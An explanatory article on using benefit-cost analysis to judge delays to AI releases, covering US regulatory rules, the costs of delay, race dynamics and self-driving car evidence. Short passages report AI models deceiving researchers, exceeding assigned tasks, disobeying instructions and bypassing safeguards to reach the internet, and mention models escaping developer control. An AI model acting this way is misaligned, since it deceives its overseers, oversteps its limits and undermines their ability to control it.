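# Benefit-cost analysis of decisions to delay or deploy AI systems

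## What benefit-cost analysis is and where AI decisions meet it

Benefit-cost analysis, also called cost-benefit analysis, is a method for judging a decision by adding up everything people gain from it and everything they lose, in money where possible, and comparing the totals. Governments use it mainly for regulations and public investments, such as a limit on a pollutant or a new bridge.

The method also applies to deciding whether to release each powerful new AI system now, later, or never. An earlier release brings any benefits sooner, such as better medicine or cheaper everyday services. It also brings the harms sooner, and these may include a small chance of catastrophe. Anyone with a view on whether a delay is worthwhile has already weighed these benefits and harms in some way. A written analysis lets other people check the numbers and dispute them.

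### The steps, on a small example

An analyst starts by listing the options, including the option of doing nothing. Next comes the baseline, which is what would happen without the decision, because every gain and loss is a difference from it. The analyst estimates those differences, puts money values on as many as possible, and marks down the ones that arrive later by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. What is left is the net benefit:

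net benefit = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate.

In an invented example, makers sell 200,000 garden shredders a year, and a regulator is considering requiring a $30 switch that stops the blades when the lid opens. Half of all new shredders already have the switch and would still have it without the rule, so the rule changes only the other 100,000 machines and costs $3 million for each year's sales. An analyst who ignored this baseline would estimate twice that cost and would also credit the rule with preventing injuries that the existing switches already prevent.

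Suppose we estimate from accident records that the switch would prevent 0.4 deaths and 100 injuries over the life of those 100,000 machines. US agencies value each expected death avoided at about $10 million or more. At $10 million a death and $20,000 an injury, the harm prevented is worth $6 million. The accidents would have happened five years after the sale on average, so at a discount rate of 3 per cent the $6 million is worth about $5.2 million at the time of sale. The net benefit is $2.2 million for each year's sales.

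The regulator could instead choose a $1 warning label, which prevents a tenth as much harm as the switch, or the switch plus a blade brake, which together cost $100 and prevent a third more harm than the switch alone.

| Option | Cost | Discounted benefit | Net benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | $0 | $0 | – |
| Label | $0.1m | $0.5m | $0.4m | $5.20 |
| Switch | $3.0m | $5.2m | $2.2m | $1.70 |
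| Switch and brake | $10.0m | $6.9m | −$3.1m | $0.70 |

The switch is the better rule. Although the label yields the most benefit per dollar, choosing it instead would give up $1.8 million of net benefit on each year's sales.

### Willingness to pay and the compensation test

The money values in such a table represent willingness to pay, which is the most a person would give up to get a benefit or avoid a harm. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million for a change that prevents one death on average. Economists estimate these amounts from behaviour, for instance from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs, or from surveys.

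Willingness to accept is the least a person would take to put up with a harm, and it is often higher than willingness to pay. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, directs analysts to research on how far the two diverge for different kinds of outcome. Which measure is appropriate depends on who has a right to what. A buyer who wants a safer shredder can reasonably be asked what they would pay for the safety, but a bystander endangered by someone else's product has a fair case for the higher figure. Most people affected by an AI release are bystanders in this sense.

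Adding up dollars across people needs some justification, since the shredder rule doesn't leave everyone better off. A careful buyer pays $30 more and gets almost nothing for it. The usual justification is the Kaldor–Hicks principle, or compensation test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A decision passes if the winners could pay the losers in full and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do. In the example, the rule passes because the people the switch protects could give the buyers $3 million and keep $2.2 million.

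Defenders of the test say that it separates the question of how much there is from the question of who gets it, and that governments can address the second through taxes and benefits. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, takes roughly this view. A standard analysis counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it, and Cordes would have analysts report separately who gains and who loses, then let politicians weigh the two. An obvious objection is that compensation doesn't help the losers if nobody pays it. The test is also of little use when the whole purpose of a policy is to move money between people, because one person's gain cancels another's loss. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that such rules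 should be exempt from the analysis.

The compensation test is also hard to apply to catastrophes. A worker who loses a job to an AI system could, in principle, be compensated, but people who die cannot be, and if everyone died there would be nobody left to pay compensation. Analysts deal with this by valuing the risk in advance, while the people who bear it are alive and could accept payment for it. This works tolerably well for small risks from products such as shredders. What people pay to avoid small personal risks is a much less reliable basis for valuing the avoidance of a risk that everyone dies together.

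### Who has to use it

US federal agencies have had to analyse their major regulations for over forty years, currently under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. Any president can revoke an executive order, and Dudley (2025) notes in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* that it is unusual for one to survive thirty years with only minor amendments. Under the order, an agency must identify the problem it means to solve, such as a failure of private markets. It must also assess the costs and benefits of the available options, "including the alternative of not regulating", and consider important effects that it cannot quantify. Unless a statute requires otherwise, it should then choose the approach with the greatest net benefits.

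The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews the results. Graham and Noe (2026) recount in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* that President Trump extended the review in 2025 to independent agencies, which had long been outside it. These agencies include the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Graham and Noe also see courts increasingly expecting agencies to weigh costs against benefits, and they name AI among the subjects on which agencies will have to work together.

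OMB's instructions for the analysis are in Circular A-4, first issued in September 2003. They took effect in 2004 for proposed rules that count as "economically significant". Graham, then head of OIRA, explained in the memorandum *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* that these are generally rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million. Circular A-94 covers federal spending programmes.

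Two provisions of the 2003 text bear directly on AI. One is break-even analysis, which the Circular calls threshold analysis. When an agency cannot estimate an important effect, it can work out how large the effect would have to be for the benefits to equal the costs, and then ask whether that size is plausible. Suppose nobody knew how many deaths the shredder switch prevents. The injuries it prevents are worth about $1.7 million after discounting, which leaves $1.3 million of the cost to cover. Preventing one death for every seven years of sales would cover it. A regulator may feel able to judge whether the switch prevents at least that many deaths without being able to estimate the actual number.

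The other provision deals with uncertainty. For rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, OMB expects a formal quantitative analysis that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. Where data are missing, the agency may get these probabilities by questioning experts in a structured way. A rule that held back a leading AI system could easily reach the $1 billion threshold, and its analysts would then have to estimate probabilities for harms that have never happened.

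Under the 2003 text, agencies are to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. This rule is a poor fit for AI. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if an AI catastrophe killed people everywhere in equal proportion, about 96 per cent of the deaths would fall outside the main table.

In 2023 the Biden administration rewrote the Circular. OMB published a draft in April, received 4,492 comments on it, and replaced the 2003 text with the final version on 9 November. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) lists the main changes: a default discount rate of 2 per cent, optional extra weight for effects on poorer people, and more room for counting effects abroad. Agencies began applying the new version to proposed rules on 1 March 2024 and used it for less than a year. On 31 January 2025 President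 Trump ordered OMB to reinstate the 2003 version, which it did on 12 February in Memorandum M-25-15. Epstein Becker & Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation* explains that the same order requires agencies to repeal ten regulations for every new one they issue. A new AI rule would have to meet this requirement too, however large its net benefits.

The 2003 Circular was probably still in force in December 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows no successor through its entry of 24 June 2026. The evidence after that is indirect. The government's docket, *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review*, lists a Homeland Security rule on fees received for review on 20 August, and in November Leiserson and Bryant were still objecting to the analysis that OIRA requires.

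Other governments have similar systems. British departments follow the Treasury's Green Book when they appraise policies, and they write impact assessments for significant regulations. The European Commission prepares impact assessments for its major proposals, and a Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines them. Neither system requires analysts to reduce everything to a single sum of money.

Dudley, who once ran OIRA, stresses that in Washington, too, the analysis informs a decision without settling it, since officials also have to consider the law, politics and fairness. Agencies' analyses also fall well short of the instructions. Robinson says that many analyses of major regulations lack reasonably complete estimates, and that some contain no figures for benefits at all. She is unsure how much of this is due to missing data, lack of time or training, disagreement with the requirements, or fear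 of undermining a policy the administration wants. If agencies struggle to quantify the effects of ordinary regulations, their analyses of AI decisions are unlikely to give clear answers.

### How AI's benefits become a rule's costs

The labels in an analysis of an AI rule often confuse first-time readers. When a rule slows AI down, the good that AI would have done in the meantime counts as a *cost* of the rule, and the harms that the rule prevents count as its *benefits*. The rule's headline cost may therefore include very little actual spending. Much of it may come from cures that arrive later and services that stay expensive for longer.

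Suppose a rule keeps an AI system off the market for some months. The public would have gained $10 billion from using it in that time, and the wait removes expected harm worth $12 billion. In an analysis of the rule, the avoided harm is the benefit and the lost use is the cost, so the net benefit is $2 billion. If the analysis is instead of immediate release, with waiting as the baseline, the benefit and cost switch places and the result is a net loss of $2 billion, so both analyses favour waiting by the same amount.

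Robinson notes that calling an effect a cost or a benefit makes no difference to the net benefit, as long as the sign is right. The choice does change the totals and any ratio between them. Robinson suggests counting the resources needed to carry out a rule as costs and the changes in people's welfare as benefits, with each offsetting effect in the same column as the thing it offsets. Suppose $6 billion of the $10 billion was lives that better diagnosis would have saved, and the other $4 billion was labour and materials that firms would have saved. On Robinson's scheme, the lives are subtracted from the benefits, which fall from $12 billion to $6 billion, and the costs fall to $4 billion. The net benefit is still $2 billion, but the ratio of benefits to costs rises from 1.2 to 1.5 although the effects are the same, so net benefit is the safer number to compare.

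An AI company deciding whether to release a system has no duty to do a benefit-cost analysis. Executive Order 12866 applies to federal agencies, not to companies or Congress. A company can consider only its own revenue, legal exposure and reputation, which are a poor guide to the public's gains and losses. It collects only part of the benefit its system provides, because many customers would have paid more than the price, so it has too little reason to hurry. It also has too little reason to wait, because it bears only part of the harm. These two errors might roughly cancel for an ordinary product, but they don't when a catastrophe is possible, because a company can lose no more than it owns and the rest of the damage falls on other people.

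Even an analyst who counts everyone's gains and losses will find the gains from releasing an AI system easier to estimate than the worst losses. The gains are spread thinly over many people, but they start soon, and some can be seen in prices, wages and hospital records. The worst losses are improbable, enormous and unprecedented. The estimate of 0.4 deaths for the shredder came from accident records. Suppose an AI system might kill a million people. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths, or $10 billion at $10 million each. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $100 million. The first figure might justify a costly delay and the second might not justify a week, but the analyst has no accident records for judging which is closer to the truth.

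## Defining the options and the comparison

A company trains an AI model, lets its own staff use it, and then releases it to the public. A delay can come before any of these stages, and the gains and losses differ by stage. An analyst who compares only "deploy" with "delay" may therefore weigh the losses from delaying one stage against the safety gains from delaying another.

### What a delay holds back

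Users lose the most when a company delays only the public release, while the company can still use the model itself, which can be a large advantage. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote in September 2026 that before its general release, the Astra model was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage. It let OpenAI bring some plans forward by six months, according to a post quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). Delaying the public release does little to reduce the danger that AI speeds up the building of more dangerous AI. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would therefore allow companies to do internal research only with models they have already released.

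Delaying internal use slows that research. The public may lose nothing at first, but future models and their benefits arrive later. Delaying training postpones everything that depends on the new model, although the company can keep improving its methods in the meantime.

A company can also release a model to some people before others. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology partners because it was so good at hacking. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start before less responsible actors had similar models. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. The Next Web describes it as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. For nine weeks, only the partners had the benefits of the model. A company can also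 use a staged release to learn about a model before everyone has it.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) distinguishes a wait of fixed length from one that lasts until the model meets some condition. The post favours a fixed wait, which would start when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the exact model with an auditor. During the wait, staff could test the model for safety but not otherwise use it. Training could continue, because banning it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. A fixed wait is easy to check, and an analyst can estimate its cost in advance, but it may end before anyone has fixed the problems that the tests revealed. A wait that depends on a test avoids this problem, but its length, and therefore its cost, is unknown in advance.

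OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). In internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to reports that Gangwar (2026) summarises in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so users lost only the newer model's improvement over it. An analysis that counted the whole value of GPT-6.1 Astra would greatly overstate the cost of shelving it.

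Governments could also cap the speed of progress instead of pausing it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator facing a technology whose effects people learn about both by scaling it up and by waiting. The paper shows that an adaptive cap on the rate of scaling gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the learning process.

### The 2026 pacing proposals

The best-known proposals for delay in 2026 came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for slower growth in AI capabilities, without a halt to training. He would start with outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordinate companies in democratic countries, and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much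 about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

The November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a legal waiting period after the training of each significantly more capable model. The passage, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. During that time the company could not use the model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, as reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). In September, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models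 after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

The length of a proposed waiting period is a poor guide to how much it would slow AI down. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because every new model has to go through one. It is still much shorter than Amodei's year or two because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland's median estimates are similar. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar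 work by three and a half to five months. This agreement is weak evidence because both sets of estimates come from modelling by one group, the AI Futures Project.

Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Both may be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic says it used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If that work makes an accident less likely, the delay has a benefit even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

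Critics disagree about who should decide on a delay and how long it should last. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (Howell, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, calls for AI leaders to find their own solutions instead of handing the problem to politicians. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls for a full stop and describes 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. An analysis can only find the best of the options it includes, so it should include both a full stop and a company's voluntary wait if anyone is seriously proposing them.

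### What rivals do in the meantime

The net benefit of a delay, measured against the baseline, depends heavily on what other companies do during it. In the earlier example, the public gives up $10 billion of use and avoids $12 billion of expected harm, assuming that no other company has a similar system. Suppose instead that a rival releases one and that four-fifths of the use moves to it.

| What happens during the delay | Use lost | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
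|---|---|---|---|
| No rival system is available | $10.0bn | $12.0bn | $2.0bn |
| Use moves to an equally safe rival | $2.0bn | $2.4bn | $0.4bn |
| Use moves to a rival that does 30% more harm per use | $2.0bn | −$0.5bn | −$2.5bn |
| Use moves to a rival, but harm depends on how many systems exist | $2.0bn | $12.0bn | $10.0bn |

Delaying alone removes little risk and loses little benefit if the rival system is equally safe, and it increases the harm if the rival is more dangerous. The last row contradicts the usual argument that waiting alone is pointless. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one suitable system, so withholding a second achieves little. But if each system has its own chance of escaping its developer's control, withholding one removes that system's chance of escape, while most users get nearly the same service elsewhere. An analyst therefore needs to say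 which kind of harm the delay is meant to prevent.

The rival may also be abroad. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also thinks the US can slow China in other ways and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland doubts the lead is long enough. He thinks making the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, which probably means an agreement with China. On his view, an analysis that leaves out an international agreement omits the most important option.

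### Who is delayed when a company withholds a model

The people a company wants to keep away from a model may get something similar by other means, even if no rival releases one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. The company can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish with safeguards, or publish with minimal restrictions.

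The model has three groups of users. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal a model or find a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is publicly available. Defenders are the many people who maintain and protect software. If the company withholds the weights, attackers and defenders each find a substitute at a constant hazard rate λ, the chance per year for those who do not yet have one. Commey starts with values of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which imply average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

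The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). After one year, the chance is 39 per cent for the sophisticated attackers and 50 per cent for the defenders, so withholding delays the defenders more. For opportunistic attackers the chance is close to 100 per cent, and publication gives them almost the full capability.

Commey combines these effects in a welfare function for each policy r:

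W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [bᵣ(t) − Hᵣ(t)] dt − Iᵣ

Here b is the flow of benefits, including privacy and competition, and ρ is the discount rate. H is the flow of expected harm, including opportunistic misuse, and it rises as attackers gain capability relative to defenders. I is a one-time loss that arises mainly because nobody can recall published weights.

A head start helps only if defenders finish protecting their systems before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ, the chance of this for a window of τ years is

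μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders take three months on average, so μ = 4. With Commey's attacker rate, a nine-week window, like Anthropic's, gives them a 46 per cent chance of finishing in time. Doubling the window raises this to 66 per cent, and even an unlimited window gives only 81 per cent, because the attackers may find a substitute first.

Commey finds that each of the four policies comes out best for some inputs, and he does not conclude that companies should publish. How often each policy wins depends heavily on the ranges he allows. The rates in the model are also assumptions, since he keeps the evidence from actual releases and cyberattacks separate from the model's settings. His more useful result is a list of what to estimate before a release: how soon each group would get a substitute, how fast defenders can act, and how many new attackers public access would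 create.

### When a shared catastrophe drops out of the choice

Companies and governments also react to each other, so each may find delay unattractive even when all would gain from waiting together. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. In the model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both players equally.

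A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. The first player to deploy wins a prize of 100 unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening and would make each player lose 1,000. The leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. The follower faces the same catastrophe but gets no prize, so its expected payoff is −200. Both would do better if neither deployed, which would leave each at zero, but a player who expects the other to deploy gains 80 by going first. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000, the payoffs become −1,920 and −2,000, and the gain from going first is still 80, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect that player's choice. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

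The result depends on the strong assumption that waiting doesn't change the risk. Suppose instead that when one player waits, the other feels less pressure and tests more carefully, which cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15 per cent. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the follower's expected payoff is −150, and going first is still better. If the loss is 10,000, the follower's expected payoff is −1,500, and waiting is much better than going first, which has an expected payoff of −1,920. The other strong assumption is that coming second is worth almost nothing. That looks wrong for the AI market of 2026, where Fable 5 made Anthropic the clear leader only briefly, but it might be right for a much more powerful system.

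Tan proposes two remedies. One is to split the prize equally between the players in the example, so that neither gains by going first. The other is to make whoever deploys liable for twice the damage that a catastrophe does to one player. Tan accepts that no court could enforce this after an extinction but expects the threat to deter companies beforehand. That seems optimistic, given how little of the damage a company could pay for.

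The model is a reason for benefit-cost analyses to assess a joint delay as a separate option. A company that takes its rival's release as given may correctly find that waiting alone is not worthwhile, while a government could find that it is worthwhile to make both companies wait. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

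### Whose gains and losses count

An analyst must also decide who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses enter the totals. Suppose the company in the earlier example is American and has no close rival. The delay costs it $1 billion in profit and spares it $0.1 billion in expected legal and reputational losses. Americans, including the company's owners, would have received 40 per cent of the $10 billion in benefits. The expected harm is mostly deaths in a global catastrophe, and Americans would suffer their 4 per cent share of it.

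| Whose effects count | Benefits lost | Harm avoided | Net benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $1.0bn | $0.1bn | −$0.9bn | Fails |
| Americans' | $4.0bn | $0.5bn | −$3.5bn | Fails |
| Everyone's | $10.0bn | $12.0bn | $2.0bn | Passes |

The national result depends on the kind of harm. The delay would pass the national test if at least a third of the avoided harm would have fallen on Americans, which could happen if the main danger were cyberattacks on American companies. Giving standing to people not yet born could change all these totals again.

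Counting only national effects can also make a decision look better than a global count would. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a company statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, the main totals would leave out most of the people who lost access. With a modest gain in American security, the benefits of such an order could exceed its costs in the national count but fall short once foreign users' losses were included.

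## Estimating what a delay costs

When an AI system is delayed, users lose their surplus, which is the amount they would have paid for the system beyond its price, and the maker loses profit. Firms get less done, researchers make slower progress, and some people die who would have lived with a better diagnosis. The maker's chips may also sit idle.

Adding all of these together would count some losses twice. If a designer finishes jobs faster with an AI system, the extra output is a productivity gain, but it is also part of why the designer would pay for the system. The cost of idle chips overlaps with lost profit in a similar way. Suppose a company owns $4 billion of chips that will be obsolete in four years. Leaving them idle for six months wastes $500 million, but the company would have recovered that sum from its customers, so an analyst who has already counted the lost revenue has counted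 the chips too. If the company runs its older models on the chips during the delay, it avoids most of this waste.

### Gains that are lost and gains that arrive late

Some gains lose little value when they are delayed. A firm that planned to use a new model to rewrite its payroll software, for a one-time saving of $1 million, can still do so six months later. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the wait costs the firm about $15,000. But a patient who dies during those six months gets nothing from a diagnosis that becomes possible afterwards.

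Most of AI's benefits come as a yearly stream, and a delay removes part of the stream for good. If a benefit of B a year starts d years late, the cost is

B × (1 − e^(−rd)) / r ≈ B × d

where r is the discount rate. The approximation is very good for short delays. For a steady benefit of $12 billion a year and a delay of six months, it gives $6 billion, and the full formula gives $5.96 billion.

Growth in B complicates this, because the cost depends on what drives the growth. The benefit might grow with the calendar, for instance as more firms put their records into digital form. A late release then catches up immediately, and the public loses only the first six months. But if the benefit grows because people gradually learn to use the system, the learning starts late too. The whole path moves back, and the benefit is lower than it would have been in every year until growth stops. The cost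 is then roughly

d × (B₀ + all later yearly increases in B, discounted to today)

where B₀ is the benefit in the first year. Suppose the benefit rises steadily from $12 billion to $48 billion a year over ten years and then stays there.

| How the benefit develops | Cost of a six-month delay |
|---|---|
| Stays at $12bn a year | $6.0bn |
| Grows to $48bn and catches up on release | $6.4bn |
| Grows to $48bn, but only starts growing on release | $21.4bn |

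An analyst who estimates B perfectly can therefore still be wrong about the cost by a factor of more than three. A successor may replace a frontier model within a year, so the cost of delaying the model depends heavily on whether the successor is also delayed, as it probably would be under Amodei's proposed waiting period.

### What users would want in return for giving up AI

The users' surplus is the part of B that economists have measured best. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month in return for a payment. Each person considered one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers plotted the share of users who would refuse at each price. The area under that curve, up to $500, is the average compensation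 users would need. It was $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year for 115 million users.

The estimated total consumer surplus from generative AI has risen quickly. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate of $97 billion for 2024, when four leading companies took in about $7 billion in the US from generative AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives figures of $116 billion for July 2025 and $183 billion for July 2026.

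These totals could be very inaccurate. The median user would want only about $11 a month, which multiplied by the number of users gives $16 billion a year. The mean is the correct figure for a total because it includes the people who value AI most, but it depends heavily on the roughly 12 per cent of respondents who turned down even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 mean. If they would all have required $1,000, the national total would be $83 billion higher. The survey's offers were also hypothetical, and people's answers to such offers are often unreliable.

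Surveys like this provide little information about the value of an unreleased model. Respondents imagined losing every AI tool at once, but a delay leaves them with the tools they already have. The tools also seem to be close substitutes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued them, and people who used several tools didn't value them significantly more. The survey also measures willingness to accept. Willingness to pay, which is usually lower, is arguably a better measure for a model that people have never used.

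Changes between surveys are somewhat more useful. The average value per user rose by $26.50 a month between July 2025 and March 2026, or $37 billion a year across all users. If better models caused the entire rise, then holding back every company's new models for three months would have cost American users about $9 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the rise must have come from people finding new uses for models they already had. Delaying only one company's model would have cost much less.

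Value per user then fell slightly between March and July 2026, although Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. The drop could be sampling error, or new users who value AI less may have lowered the average. Either way, the surveys cannot detect the value of one new model.

### Evidence on productivity

Consumer surveys miss much of what firms gain. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a Senate committee that randomised trials and other studies now cover customer support, software, legal analysis, writing and education. Such trials typically compare workers with an AI tool to workers without one. As with the surveys, comparing against no AI at all overstates the cost of a delay.

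National productivity figures have only recently begun to show an effect from AI. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that US productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 and that Brynjolfsson thinks AI has reached its "harvest phase", when firms make measurable gains after spending years reorganising around a new technology with little effect on the statistics. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist aleximas at first saw no sign of AI in the aggregate data but changed this view in March 2026, after a large upward revision. One strong year is still weak evidence, since productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for other reasons.

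Forecasts of the long-run gain from AI differ widely. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that generative AI will raise US output by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 0.66 per cent over ten years. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* attributes such disagreements to different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how fast firms adopt it, and how much they invest in the changes needed to use it well.

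In an economy of about $30 trillion, 1.5 per cent is $450 billion a year and 0.66 per cent is about $200 billion. Setting the whole technology back by one month would eventually cost about a twelfth of those amounts, or $17 billion to $37 billion. Delaying a single model would cost less, because one model accounts for only a small part of the technology. Both forecasts may be much too low, since they rely on evidence from AI's first years of use. If AI comes to do a large share of scientific research, the gains could grow for decades.

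### Self-driving cars

The best-developed estimate of the lives lost to a delay is about self-driving cars. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, published *The Enemy of Good*, which compares allowing the cars on sale when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates yearly road deaths with and without self-driving cars. The user chooses how much Americans will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, how quickly people will switch to self-driving cars, and how safe those cars will be at first and later. The model doesn't predict any of these inputs, so Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations of them. Early release saved more lives in the short term under most combinations, and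 in the long term under all of them.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. They are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on near perfection, and sales start in 2040. People trust the cars more, so they reach 80 per cent of miles in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070. The delay therefore means 520,000 fewer lives saved, or 26,000 for each year of waiting. RAND disclosed that co-author Nidhi Kalra's husband ran a self-driving vehicle company and stated that this had no influence on the work.

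A simplified version shows where the result comes from. Suppose that 40,000 people a year would die on the roads without self-driving cars, and that RAND's assumptions about safety and adoption hold.

| Policy | Lives saved over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Release now, 10% safer than human drivers | 840,000 |
| Release now, 50% more dangerous than human drivers at first | 822,000 |
| Wait 20 years until 90% safer | 432,000 |
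| Wait 5 years until 90% safer | 864,000 |

Releasing now saves almost twice as many lives as waiting 20 years, which is close to RAND's ratio. Safety at the time of release has little effect on the result. Cars that were 50 per cent more dangerous at first would kill about 1,900 extra people in their first five years, when few of them were on the road, and would save far more lives later. The length of the wait matters much more. If engineers could make the cars 90 per cent safer in five years without selling them to the public, waiting would be slightly better than releasing now. The two policies break even at a wait of just under six years.

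RAND's case therefore depends largely on the assumption that cars improve slowly without widespread use, because small test fleets don't cover enough miles to learn from. Proving that the cars are safe also takes a long time. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability in terms of injuries and deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which the test fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive.

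Driverless taxis have since supplied some real data. Waymo, the largest US operator, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone (841 fewer) and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death (55 fewer).

These are the company's own figures, but independent researchers have found something similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million of the miles, removed duplicate and trivial crash reports, and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower than human drivers' for all such crashes and 81 per cent lower for those with injuries. In Austin, where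 the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher. Other companies don't disclose their mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

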